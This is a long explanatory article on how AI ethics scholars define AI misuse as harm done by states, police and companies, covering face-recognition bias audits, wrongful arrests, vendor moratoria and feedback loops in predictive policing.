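# How AI ethics scholars frame AI misuse as harm by states, police and corporations

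## Two meanings of AI misuse

AI ethics is the study of how artificial intelligence affects people's rights, safety and chances in life, and of who should answer for the harm it does. One group of scholars and campaigners in the field, most of them based in the United States, holds that governments, police forces and companies are the main misusers of AI. Its best-known members are the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, the sociologist Ruha Benjamin and the former Google manager Meredith Whittaker. They write mostly about systems that these institutions already run, such as software that matches a face in a photograph to a name, and about the people the systems are used on.

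Researchers on AI and security tend to use "misuse" to mean deliberately using a tool to cause harm. Their typical misuser is a fraudster with a cloned voice, a hacker, or a terrorist who wants help with a weapon. In the institutional sense, misuse is harmful use of AI by a state, a police force or a company, even when the use is lawful and the product works as its seller promised.

### Misuse as harmful intent

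In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) defined misuse in the security sense, and later writers still use their definition. They called a practice malicious if it was "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and they judged harm from the victim's point of view. The 26 authors drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford of specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism.

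Misuse in this sense depends on intent, so a government can misuse AI just as a criminal can. The first political threat listed in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is state use of automated surveillance to suppress dissent. The report illustrates it with a story in which the state misuses software that works as intended. An office worker called Avinash posts angry rants about official inaction, then orders materials for a protest sign and a few smoke bombs. The next day a police officer comes to his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a threat.

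Still, the authors limited their analysis in ways that matter to the ethics scholars. They set aside "corporate/state control of the technology" as a system-wide issue beyond their scope, along with questions of equality and access. They thought political threats were most serious in authoritarian states. They also listed police use of face recognition on surveillance cameras as a defence against attackers, while conceding that such advances would do nothing to prevent authoritarian abuses.

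Later definitions still emphasize intent. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell exclude accidents and incompetent use, and they acknowledge that misuse is a "contentious and political concept". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) extends malicious use to practices that are not necessarily crimes, so legality does not determine what counts as misuse in the security sense either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats what a user can do with AI as depending on the user's own capability, the AI's capability, and any outside access the user brings. That scheme is not limited to lone criminals. A police force has trained staff and millions of photographs, so it may gain much more from the same software than a stalker would.

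Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the narrowest definition: misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm "against the developer's wishes". The paper is about harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole and what a developer can do to prevent them, which explains why it defines misuse this way. When the definition is applied to policing, however, it excludes harm from uses the developer intended. If a company sells surveillance software to a police force and the force uses it as the company intended, no misuse has occurred, whatever happens to the people under surveillance.

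### Misuse by the lawful buyer

Whittaker (2020) presented the institutional view to a congressional committee in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*. She pointed out that the "user" of face recognition is often a business or government that licenses it from a technology company, and that the public are its targets. Employers, landlords and police use it on people with less power than themselves, who often don't know about it and have no say. On this view, the definition of misuse starts from the effect on those people and the position of whoever holds the tool. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) apply the word to armed forces in the same way in *Mind the Gap*, where they warn of "misuses and failures" in military surveillance and targeting.

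Scholars came to this view by different routes. Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League after face-analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask, an episode she recounted to Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019). The League combines research with campaigning. Its page *AI Surveillance* treats tracking by police, governments and companies as a harm of AI, and invites people who believe AI has harmed them to file a report. Benjamin, a Princeton professor, is known for the phrase "New Jim Code", which refers to technologies that reproduce racial inequity while seeming more objective than older forms of discrimination.

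Gebru wrote *Gender Shades*, an audit of face software, with Buolamwini, and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The MacArthur Foundation, one of DAIR's funders, describes it as a counterweight to large technology companies' influence on AI research. Whittaker and the scholar Kate Crawford founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study the social effects of AI. Whittaker later became president of the organisation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, and the AI Now Institute has also listed her as its chief advisor.

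Gebru and Whittaker each left Google in a dispute, which partly explains why neither trusts companies to police themselves. According to Time, Whittaker helped lead staff protests over alleged sexual harassment and Google's AI work for the US military. The company gave way on both issues. She resigned in 2019, saying Google had retaliated against her and forced her to abandon her work on AI ethics, which Google denied.

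Gebru's departure followed a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. She says Google fired her. Google's research chief, Jeff Dean, wrote in an email to staff that the paper ignored relevant research, and that Gebru had set conditions for staying, which Google declined to meet before accepting her resignation.

The two sides have never agreed on who ended the job, but Gebru's argument does not depend on the answer. In an interview for The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she described proposing that developers document their datasets and test results, as makers of electronic components do. She said such a proposal fails inside a company once it means hiring five people where one would do, or spending three years on a product that could ship in a month. Managers also have a reason not to look for problems, since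 they must fix any they find. This argument about incentives applies more generally than the two departures, which involved one firm and cannot show that self-regulation fails everywhere. Gebru concludes from it that the law should make companies prove they have assessed a system's effects.

### One tool, three users

Suppose a company sells a face-search tool. A user uploads a stranger's photograph, and the software returns the closest matches from a database, with names. Three examples of users show where the definitions of misuse differ.

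| Use | Misuser in the security sense | Misuser in the institutional sense | Did the tool fail? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stalker learns a stranger's name | The stalker | Not the stalker; perhaps the company that sold to all comers | No | Limits on access |
| Police identify the wrong suspect | Nobody, since nobody meant harm | The police force | Yes | Accuracy standards |
| Police correctly identify peaceful protesters | The force, if it means to suppress dissent | The police force | No | A ban on the use |

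The security sense of misuse fits the stalker easily, because his intent is plain and the natural response is to keep the tool from him. Brundage and colleagues suggested a model in which customers send queries to a central provider without holding the technology, and Shah and colleagues would restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Neither measure would hinder a police force, which is the kind of customer that passes vetting.

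More accurate software may not be enough to prevent misuse of face recognition by police, although it is the obvious remedy when the tool fails by picking out the wrong suspect. Whittaker cites the Florida prosecution of Willie Allen Lynch, whom police identified by running a phone picture through a face-recognition system. The match had a very low confidence score, and the defence never learned of the score or even of the search. Greater accuracy would not have fixed this lack of disclosure, whether or not Lynch was the man in the picture. The remedy is a rule requiring police and prosecutors to disclose such searches and their confidence scores.

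The two definitions differ most over police use of face recognition on protesters. At the hearing where Whittaker testified, Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, said that Baltimore police had used it to monitor protesters after the death of Freddie Gray, according to IAPP's *Lawmakers (continue to) grapple with how to regulate facial recognition*. Under the 2018 security definition, this was malicious use if the police wanted to frighten people off the streets, but ordinary policing if they sincerely wanted to keep order. Motive matters much less under the institutional definition, because people who expect the police to identify them may stay at home either way.

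Accuracy standards don't help the protesters, because a more accurate tool identifies more of them. Whittaker quotes the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who called face recognition "incredibly harmful when it's inaccurate and incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets". She asked Congress to halt its use in sensitive social and political settings, by companies as well as governments, and warned that weak standards could amount to "checkbox certification" for the vendors. Eight months earlier, Buolamwini had asked for a moratorium on police adoption until proper regulation was in place. San Francisco went further in the same month as Whittaker's request. Common Dreams (2019) reported that the city's ban stopped police and other city agencies from using the technology but left companies and private citizens free to do so, so it did not cover the stalker's use.

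The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, took the opposite side in its *Statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform Regarding Facial Recognition* (2019). It accepted that Congress could do more to make government use fair and reliable, but called bans and moratoriums misguided because they would make police less effective at protecting communities. This objection has some force against a ban on the technology itself, since the case against cataloguing a peaceful march does not by itself show that police should never search for a murder suspect's face. It has much less force against a ban on one use, such as identifying people at lawful protests, and the protest example supports only that narrower ban.

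### Cases on the boundary

A hacking group that works for a government is an institutional misuser under both definitions, and security researchers have always included such groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, states that state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The usual remedy is for the provider to close the hacker's account, but this doesn't work once a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical values that let anyone run it, because nobody can recall them.

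Another example is a police officer who uses the force's face-search system to find a former partner. As with the stalker, the intent is malicious, so the security sense covers it. Product-safety law would cover it too, since the draft EU AI Act, as quoted in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), defines misuse as use outside the purpose the provider intended. The institutional sense fits less well because the officer is breaking the force's rules, but it adds the questions of who gave so many officers access and whether anyone checked the search logs. Limits on outside access don't stop an authorised user, so the practical remedies are audits, discipline and rules on permitted purposes.

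The hardest case is a company that releases a model carelessly. In 2022 Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion, and within about a month Congresswoman Anna Eshoo called for an investigation into its misuse. If misuse requires intent, the people who made harmful images were the misusers and the company was, at worst, negligent. The institutional sense of misuse can include the company, but only loosely, because releasing a product is not quite the same as using it. "Negligence" is probably the better word. The two groups favor similar remedies, however. Brundage and colleagues asked whether some AI research should undergo a risk assessment before publication, and Gebru wants companies to bear the burden of proving that they have assessed their risks.

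These cases show a weakness in the institutional definition. If misuse can be legal, intended and technically flawless, then calling something misuse means saying that it does more harm than it should, and people will disagree about that. A police chief could fairly reply that critics who use the word are disguising a political objection as a technical one. But the security definition also requires a value judgement, since someone has to decide which outcomes are harmful and whose wishes count.

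### A dispute over priority

Neither definition excludes the other's central cases, so much of the disagreement is about which cases deserve attention first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists "malicious surveillance" under malicious actors and misuse, alongside disinformation and automated censorship. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has chapters on malicious use that cover criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but none is devoted to police surveillance. The report states that it concentrates on emerging risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems and is meant to complement work on broader social effects. This is therefore a choice of scope, but it affects what policymakers will read about.

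In 2018, Brundage and colleagues wrote that work on AI's social effects had so far paid more attention to "unintentional forms of AI misuse such as algorithmic bias" than to deliberate attacks, and they offered their study partly to fill that gap. Ethics scholars have made the opposite complaint since 2023. Brundage and colleagues also called bias a form of misuse, and they named AI Now among the ventures where technical experts had made a valuable contribution to policy.

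## Face recognition: from unequal error rates to police use

The best-known evidence for the institutional view of misuse comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which measured how often three commercial products gave a face the wrong gender label and compared the results by skin type. Gender classification cannot identify anyone, unlike the face recognition that police use to look for suspects. Linking the study to wrongful arrests therefore requires further evidence that face recognition also makes more mistakes on some groups, that it makes them with the kind of photographs police have, and that officers act on those mistakes.

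### The *Gender Shades* audit

Researchers test face software on standard collections of photographs. If a collection contains few dark-skinned women, a product can get many of them wrong and still score highly. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the skin type of the people in two such collections and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, and 86.2% of Adience, a benchmark for gender classification. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A.

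The imbalance comes largely from how researchers gather faces. They collect pictures of celebrities and people in the news, because these are plentiful and already labeled with names. They also tend to pick out the faces with detection software, so anyone the software misses is left out of the collection. The researchers who built the IJB-A dataset avoided detectors and tried for geographic variety, yet four in five of their subjects were still lighter-skinned.

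Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament, which governments post online under permissive licences. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden) because these countries elect many women and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Three people labelled the faces by gender and by skin type, using dermatology's six-point Fitzpatrick scale for the latter, and a dermatologist settled the final skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Their collection was 53.6% lighter-skinned and 44.6% female.

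In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. These are the shares of faces that each product mislabelled:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
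| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A buyer who saw only the last column would not have known that two of the products failed on about a third of darker-skinned women. Separate figures for skin type and for gender would also have hidden much of the problem. Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so its problem was with darker-skinned women in particular.

Poor photographs could also have explained the unequal error rates, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members of parliament included many people of each skin type. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. As a possible cause, they suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting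 gender, that were rare in the companies' training data.

### The follow-up audit

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 to see whether publicly naming the companies had changed anything. All three had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The error rate on darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5% for Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% for Face++, and from 34.7% to 17.0% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women.

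The contrast suggests that publicity worked, but nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. The retested companies also knew which portraits would be used. Still, the speed of the repair shows that physics did not make the gap unavoidable. Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy* reported Buolamwini making this point against people who blamed physics. The quick repair also helps the industry's case, because a company that can fix a fault in months may reasonably ask why lawmakers should ban the product.

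### Do the gaps carry over to face recognition?

Press coverage of *Gender Shades* mostly ignored the difference between labelling a face and recognising it, according to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023). Buolamwini and Gebru had asked for separate tests of identification. The US standards agency, NIST, published a large set of such tests in 2019 and found that most face-recognition algorithms performed unequally across demographic groups.

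Face-recognition software scores how alike two photographs are and reports a match if the score passes a cutoff. A higher cutoff produces fewer false matches between different people but more missed matches. Vendors and critics have argued over this setting. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amazon's Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default cutoff of 80%, when Amazon's documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that a police force could use the default too.

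For the latest tables in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, dated March 2025, testers compared high-quality portraits of different people who shared a sex, an age group and a region of birth, and counted the false matches. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, false matches across the ten best-performing algorithms were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. The top algorithm made a false match about once in 15,000 comparisons for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about once in 50 for West African women over 65. Missed matches varied much less across groups.

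These ratios call for some caution because estimates for narrow groups are noisy, country of birth is a rough stand-in for race, and a visa photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. The chief scientist of one leading vendor told the Federation of American Scientists that the company sees a gap of about 1.5 times between racial groups in practice.

In a further reply from vendors, the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that NIST's 2019 report named six suppliers of database-search software with "undetectable" differences in false positives. Baker (2022), in *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition*, argued that the disparities mostly came from a couple of technical problems. Both are right that large gaps are not inevitable. But some vendors have narrowed their gaps since 2018 while others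 have let them grow, so a police force cannot assume that its own software has small gaps. That software may also be out of date. Slides by NIST's Patrick Grother show broad gains in accuracy and list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

Searching a database also multiplies the opportunities for error. If the software compares a suspect's photograph with *N* faces, and each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match, the expected number of false matches is *N* × *f*. At the overall rate NIST uses for its demographic table, 0.00003, a search of 1.6 million mugshots would produce about 48 false matches. Search systems therefore need a far stricter cutoff, or a person to sort through the results. Groups with a higher *f* will account for more of the false matches, provided the database holds many of their members. NIST warns that some search software works differently and needs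 separate tests.

The best systems now make few errors when the photographs are good and the cutoff for a match is strict. In NIST's test on 1.6 million mugshots, the top system wrongly named someone in about one search in 300 and missed a correct match about once in 2,000. Errors on that test fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. Police often have worse pictures. A leading system missed one match in 500 with mugshots, but one in 30 when kiosk photographs were searched against visa portraits, and blurred faces from shop cameras are harder still to match. Nobody has a large collection of such images with known identities, so estimates of the racial gap in error rates in real investigations are inferences from easier tests, though reasonable ones.

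### Wrongful arrests

By June 2026, police in the United States had wrongfully arrested 15 people after relying on incorrect face-recognition results, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Most of the 15 are Black. The count has risen from at least eight in January 2025, as recorded in the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). The number of known cases is probably at least 16, because the ACLU's list of states does not include Kentucky, where police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for a cheque fraud at a bank he had not visited.

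One of the white people on it is Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. Her case shows that the software may have little to do with the final mistake. A woman had used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars from a bank in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, were investigating a similar fraud and ran photographs from the suspects' fake IDs through their own face-recognition software. It returned Lipps as a possible match, and West Fargo police passed her name on.

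Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that their colleagues had also searched the bank's surveillance images, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The police chief later conceded that a match to the picture on a fake ID is not a match to the person carrying it. A detective then compared the surveillance video with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs and made her a suspect, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). The county prosecutor's office asked for a warrant, and a judge granted it.

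US Marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in custody, some of it while contesting extradition. She says she had never been to Fargo. Her lawyers have found no sign that officers checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. West Fargo's detectives had the same lead but brought no charges because they thought the evidence was too weak. Lipps sued in September 2026, and Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported in December that the city wanted the case dismissed.

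The software may not have made an error here. It searched for faces like the one on the card, and Lipps's may have closely resembled it. The detectives misunderstood what the search had covered, and then someone comparing photographs confirmed their mistake. In Robert Dillon's case, the software did fail. A sheriff's employee in Jacksonville, Florida, ran grainy images of a suspect through a search that returned Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. A witness then picked his photograph from a line-up. Dillon's lawsuit alleges that police did not tell the court that a licence-plate search had found no trace of his car near the scene.

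Human review is the standard safeguard against false matches, but it is weak. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, explain that a false match is usually somebody who looks like the suspect. If the others in a line-up look less like the suspect, the witness will tend to choose the lookalike. At least seven of the wrongful arrests followed line-ups of this kind. Officers who compare the pictures themselves can be misled by the same resemblance. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the software is often better than people at matching faces, so a reviewer may be unable to catch its errors on hard images.

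Independent evidence, such as a phone record or an alibi, avoids the problem. A settlement in Detroit bars police from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a line-up, and Indiana has put a similar rule into law. Police in Florence already had a policy of treating matches only as leads, but it did not protect Osorio. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported in November that a federal judge had let Osorio's suit against the detective continue. The judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

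Police can point to many more successes. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York's police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, and that police in New Delhi identified almost 3,000 missing children. The sixteen known mistakes show how the harm happens, but comparing them with these figures does not give an error rate. An arrest is not a conviction, and mistakes come to light only when someone learns that police ran a search, which police often do not disclose.

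### The 2020 moratoria

Some companies stopped selling to police before most of these arrests. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced it would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for a year that month, then extended the ban indefinitely in 2021. Microsoft also said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed its use, but Congress did not pass one.

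The promises were narrower than they sounded. In 2023 IBM took a British government contract for a biometrics platform that included face matching. In 2024 a US Justice Department inventory listed an early-stage FBI project that used Rekognition to go through images and video. Microsoft went further than its promise in one respect when it announced in 2022 that it would retire the gender labels that *Gender Shades* had tested.

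The moratoria did little to stop police from using face recognition, because other companies sold it. Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs scraped from the internet, is now among the most widely used suppliers to US law enforcement, and its customers include West Fargo's police. Of the 14 wrongful arrests that Yu and Wessler listed in April 2026, 11 came after the companies' announcements. Voluntary restraint by three companies could not replace a rule that binds the police themselves. More than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition.

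### Benjamin's New Jim Code

Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) offers a broader account of why fixing the product may not fix the harm. The "New Jim Code" of the book refers to the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South. Benjamin divides it into four dimensions:

- **Engineered inequity** is technology that amplifies existing hierarchies, whatever its makers intended. One example is a 2016 online beauty contest with software as the judge, in which nearly all the winners were white.
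- **Default discrimination** comes from design that ignores social history. Predictive policing trained on old police records is the standard case.
- **Coded exposure** describes people whom a technology fails to see properly and yet opens to scrutiny. Film makers long calibrated colour film for white skin, while the state watched Black people closely.
- **Technological benevolence** covers products sold as a kindness or a cure for bias that extend control, such as electronic ankle monitors offered as an alternative to jail.

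The findings of *Gender Shades* fit default discrimination well, since the companies apparently never checked how well their products worked on darker-skinned women. Coded exposure leads to the harder conclusion that fixing this failure can also cause harm. Polaroid sold a camera with a button that boosted the flash, which made dark skin easier to photograph. South Africa's apartheid government used Polaroid equipment to make the passbooks that controlled where Black people could go, and better pictures of Black faces made that system more effective. By the same reasoning, a face-recognition system with balanced training data would misidentify fewer Black people but also find more of them.

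Benjamin's categories are broad enough to fit most technologies that have harmed a minority, and a city council can't use them to predict which system will do harm or how much. Finding people is also not harmful in itself, as the case of the missing children in New Delhi shows. The argument holds where the search has an unjust purpose or where nothing limits who may be searched for. Guariglia (2025) goes further in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, treating the technology as too dangerous for police even if it were fully accurate. That conclusion assumes that no legal limit on police would hold, and the Florence case gives this assumption some support.

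Greater accuracy addresses one objection, that the software points to innocent people, and more often in some groups than in others. It would probably have spared Dillon, but it would not have helped Lipps, whose arrest resulted from a misunderstanding between two police departments. It also does not affect whether defendants learn of a search or whether police may catalogue a lawful protest.

### Mobile Fortify

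US immigration agents' use of face recognition now tests this reasoning outside ordinary policing. Their phone app, Mobile Fortify, lets an agent photograph someone's face in the street and search government databases for a name and immigration status. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in 2025 and later published an internal document stating that people cannot refuse a scan and that the government keeps the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago alleged in a lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

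One problem is that the app makes mistakes. In the same month, 404 Media reported on testimony that it had returned two different names for one woman during a raid, at least one of which must have been wrong. Such mistakes matter more if agents trust the app over other evidence. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said officials had told the committee that a match was "definitive" and that an agent could disregard a birth certificate. The Department of Homeland Security has said that the app is lawful and uses a high cutoff for matches.

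A perfect matching algorithm would prevent the mix-up over names, but an agent could still wrongly detain a correctly identified person because their immigration record was out of date. A perfect algorithm would also make street scans more useful, giving agents a reason to carry out more of them. People who want stricter immigration enforcement will see that as a benefit, since the app would lead agents to people they can legally remove. But the citizens agents scan would still have no right to refuse, and the government would still keep their photographs for 15 years.

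## Policing data and corporate power

Predictive policing software uses past police data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. Benjamin uses it as the standard example of default discrimination. This criticism depends on the claim that police records describe police activity as well as crime. Whittaker instead traces institutional harm to the companies that build AI and the customers they sell it to.

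### What police records measure

The US Justice Department estimates that victims report fewer than half of violent crimes to the police, and an even smaller share of household property crimes. Officers then decide what to write down. In a survey, more than a hundred retired New York police commanders said that pressure to show falling crime had led some supervisors to manipulate the figures. Some commanders went to crime scenes and talked victims out of filing complaints. Officers also had arrest quotas, and some planted drugs on innocent people to meet them.

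In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) use "dirty data" for records shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing. Richardson was then AI Now's director of policy research. She and her co-authors found thirteen places, including New York, Chicago and Baltimore, where public documents showed that police were developing or using predictive software at a time when a government investigation or court-supervised settlement had found corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing.

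In nine of the thirteen jurisdictions, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform the software. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive. Chicago was the clearest case, with strong evidence that its system had used such data. The authors thought it extremely likely that the system in New Orleans had too, but the city had disclosed too little for them to be sure.

The study could not show how the tainted records affected the forecasts. Police forces and vendors published so little that the authors could rarely draw "a straight line" from bad records to a working system. In Los Angeles, for example, police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. By the time the error became known, the force was working with PredPol, the best-known vendor, but nobody could establish whether the software had used those records. The figure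 of nine out of thirteen also cannot be generalised to American policing, because the authors chose places that were already in trouble.

Vendors reply that they leave out the worst data. PredPol said it used only the type, place and time of each crime, and excluded drug offences and traffic citations because officers have so much discretion over them. Another product, HunchLab, used calls from the public as its data on minor offences. Richardson and colleagues answer that officers also use discretion in deciding what counts as a burglary or an assault, and that callers have prejudices too. They are right that no category is free of these problems, but police have much less discretion over a car theft than over a drug arrest. A 2018 review by the US National Academies treated racial bias in calls to the police as an open question. The dirty-data argument is therefore stronger against systems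 that learn from stops and arrests than against those that learn from burglaries and car thefts.

### The feedback loop

Forecasts can also make bad records worse. If the software sends officers to a district, they find crime there, and the new records appear to confirm the forecast. Gebru described this loop in *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) and compared it to hiring software that learns from a company's past choices.

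The rule for sending out patrols can greatly affect recorded crime. In an example with invented numbers, districts A and B have equal crime, but A starts with 60 recorded offences and B with 40. Patrols detect 10 offences a month in total. If every patrol goes to the district with more records, all 10 come from A. After ten months, A has 160 records and B still has 40, so A's share of the records has risen from 60% to 80%.

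If the force instead splits its patrols in proportion to the records, A can expect six new records a month and B four. A's expected share stays at 60%. Nothing runs away, but nothing corrects the initial error either, because the patrols keep reproducing the imbalance that sent them out. Now suppose residents also report 10 offences a month, five in each district, wherever the patrols are:

| Where patrols go | New records each month | A's share after ten months | A's share in the long run |
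|---|---|---|---|
| All to the district with more records | 10 from patrols | 80% | 100% |
| All to the district with more records | 10 from patrols, 10 from residents | 70% | 75% |
| Split in proportion to records | 10 from patrols | 60% on average | 60% on average |
| Split in proportion to records | 10 from patrols, 10 from residents | 56% on average | 50% |

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied the proportional rule using a standard model from probability theory, an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a crime record, and its colour shows the district. Each day, a ball is drawn to decide where the officer goes, then put back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. When crime rates are equal, each district's long-run share of patrols depends only on luck and the starting records. If two districts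 start with 60 and 40 records, the first district's share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. If they start with 6 and 4, the standard deviation is about 15 points, so a force with few records could end up with almost any split.

Unequal crime rates produce a true runaway feedback loop. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to B, because each visit to B yields slightly more records, which lead to more visits. From an even start, though, the number of records would have to grow more than a billionfold before B drew 90% of the patrols. The process speeds up if the software discards old records, as PredPol's does. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using estimated rates of drug crime and removing 1% of the records each day. Within 1,000 days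 the model was sending the whole force to the district with 56.7% of the crime.

Victims' reports weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. When the researchers gave reports and patrol detections equal weight, the Oakland urn model no longer showed runaway feedback, but it still settled on the wrong split of patrols. Their equation gives the busier district about 60% of patrols, an error of roughly three points. An error that modest makes the loop look much less alarming for a force that relies on reports. But the researchers' simulations of PredPol remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports. The researchers also assumed that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. If people in B distrust the police and call less often, the reports themselves will steer patrols towards A.

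The paper proposes that if police spend 90% of their time in A, the force should discard 90% of the offences that patrols discover there, and only 10% of those from B. In the simulations, this brought the forecasts back towards the true crime rates without changing the software's internal workings. The loop is therefore partly an engineering fault that a competent vendor could fix. However, the repair corrects for where officers went and cannot distinguish real offences from ones they invented.

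The Oakland data came from Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who in 2016 ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug-crime records. They found that the algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. Gebru cites this as proof that PredPol reinforces inequity. The study is better evidence of what the algorithm can do with bad inputs, because the AI Incident Database notes that it did not involve actual predictions, and PredPol says it excludes drug offences.

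### The Los Angeles trial

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day patrol officers received a map marked with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, and instructions to patrol them when they had time. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day's map was selected at random to show boxes chosen by either PredPol's method or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which.

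Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on 249 days when officers had maps from a predictive policing algorithm with arrests on 261 days when they had maps from analysts. They found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested. A difference at least as large as the one they saw would arise by chance about 70% of the time. Total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly.

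Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on days when police used the algorithm's map. The paper attributes this to the higher crime rate in the places the algorithm picked. Arrests per reported crime were about the same under both kinds of map in two divisions, and lower under the algorithm's map in the third, at 8.5% against 14.9%. Adjusting for reported crime is reasonable, but it assumes that reported crime is a fair measure of real crime, which the critics dispute.

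The trial is evidence against the claim that this software makes arrests more racially skewed than a human analyst would. It cannot show that arrests were fair under either method, and Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish whether arrests were already biased. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. Because the software's and analysts' maps alternated within the same divisions, any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop. Brantingham and Mohler, two of the three authors, were co-founders and directors of PredPol. This is a reason to want an independent replication, but not to dismiss a randomised trial with published methods.

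The authors limit their conclusion to systems that forecast where crime will occur from a few kinds of reported crime. They write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or personal information, and Richardson and colleagues largely agree. The benefits are also uncertain. At average levels of patrol, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

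### Whittaker's account of corporate power

Whittaker's suspicion of AI began with concerns about bad data. According to TIME, she asked how anyone would define genocide for a system meant to recognise it, and imagined the harm if sloppy data swayed the result. At about the same time, Edward Snowden revealed how much internet data the US government was collecting from technology companies. Whittaker started studying AI and concluded that only the richest of those companies had the data and computing power it needed.

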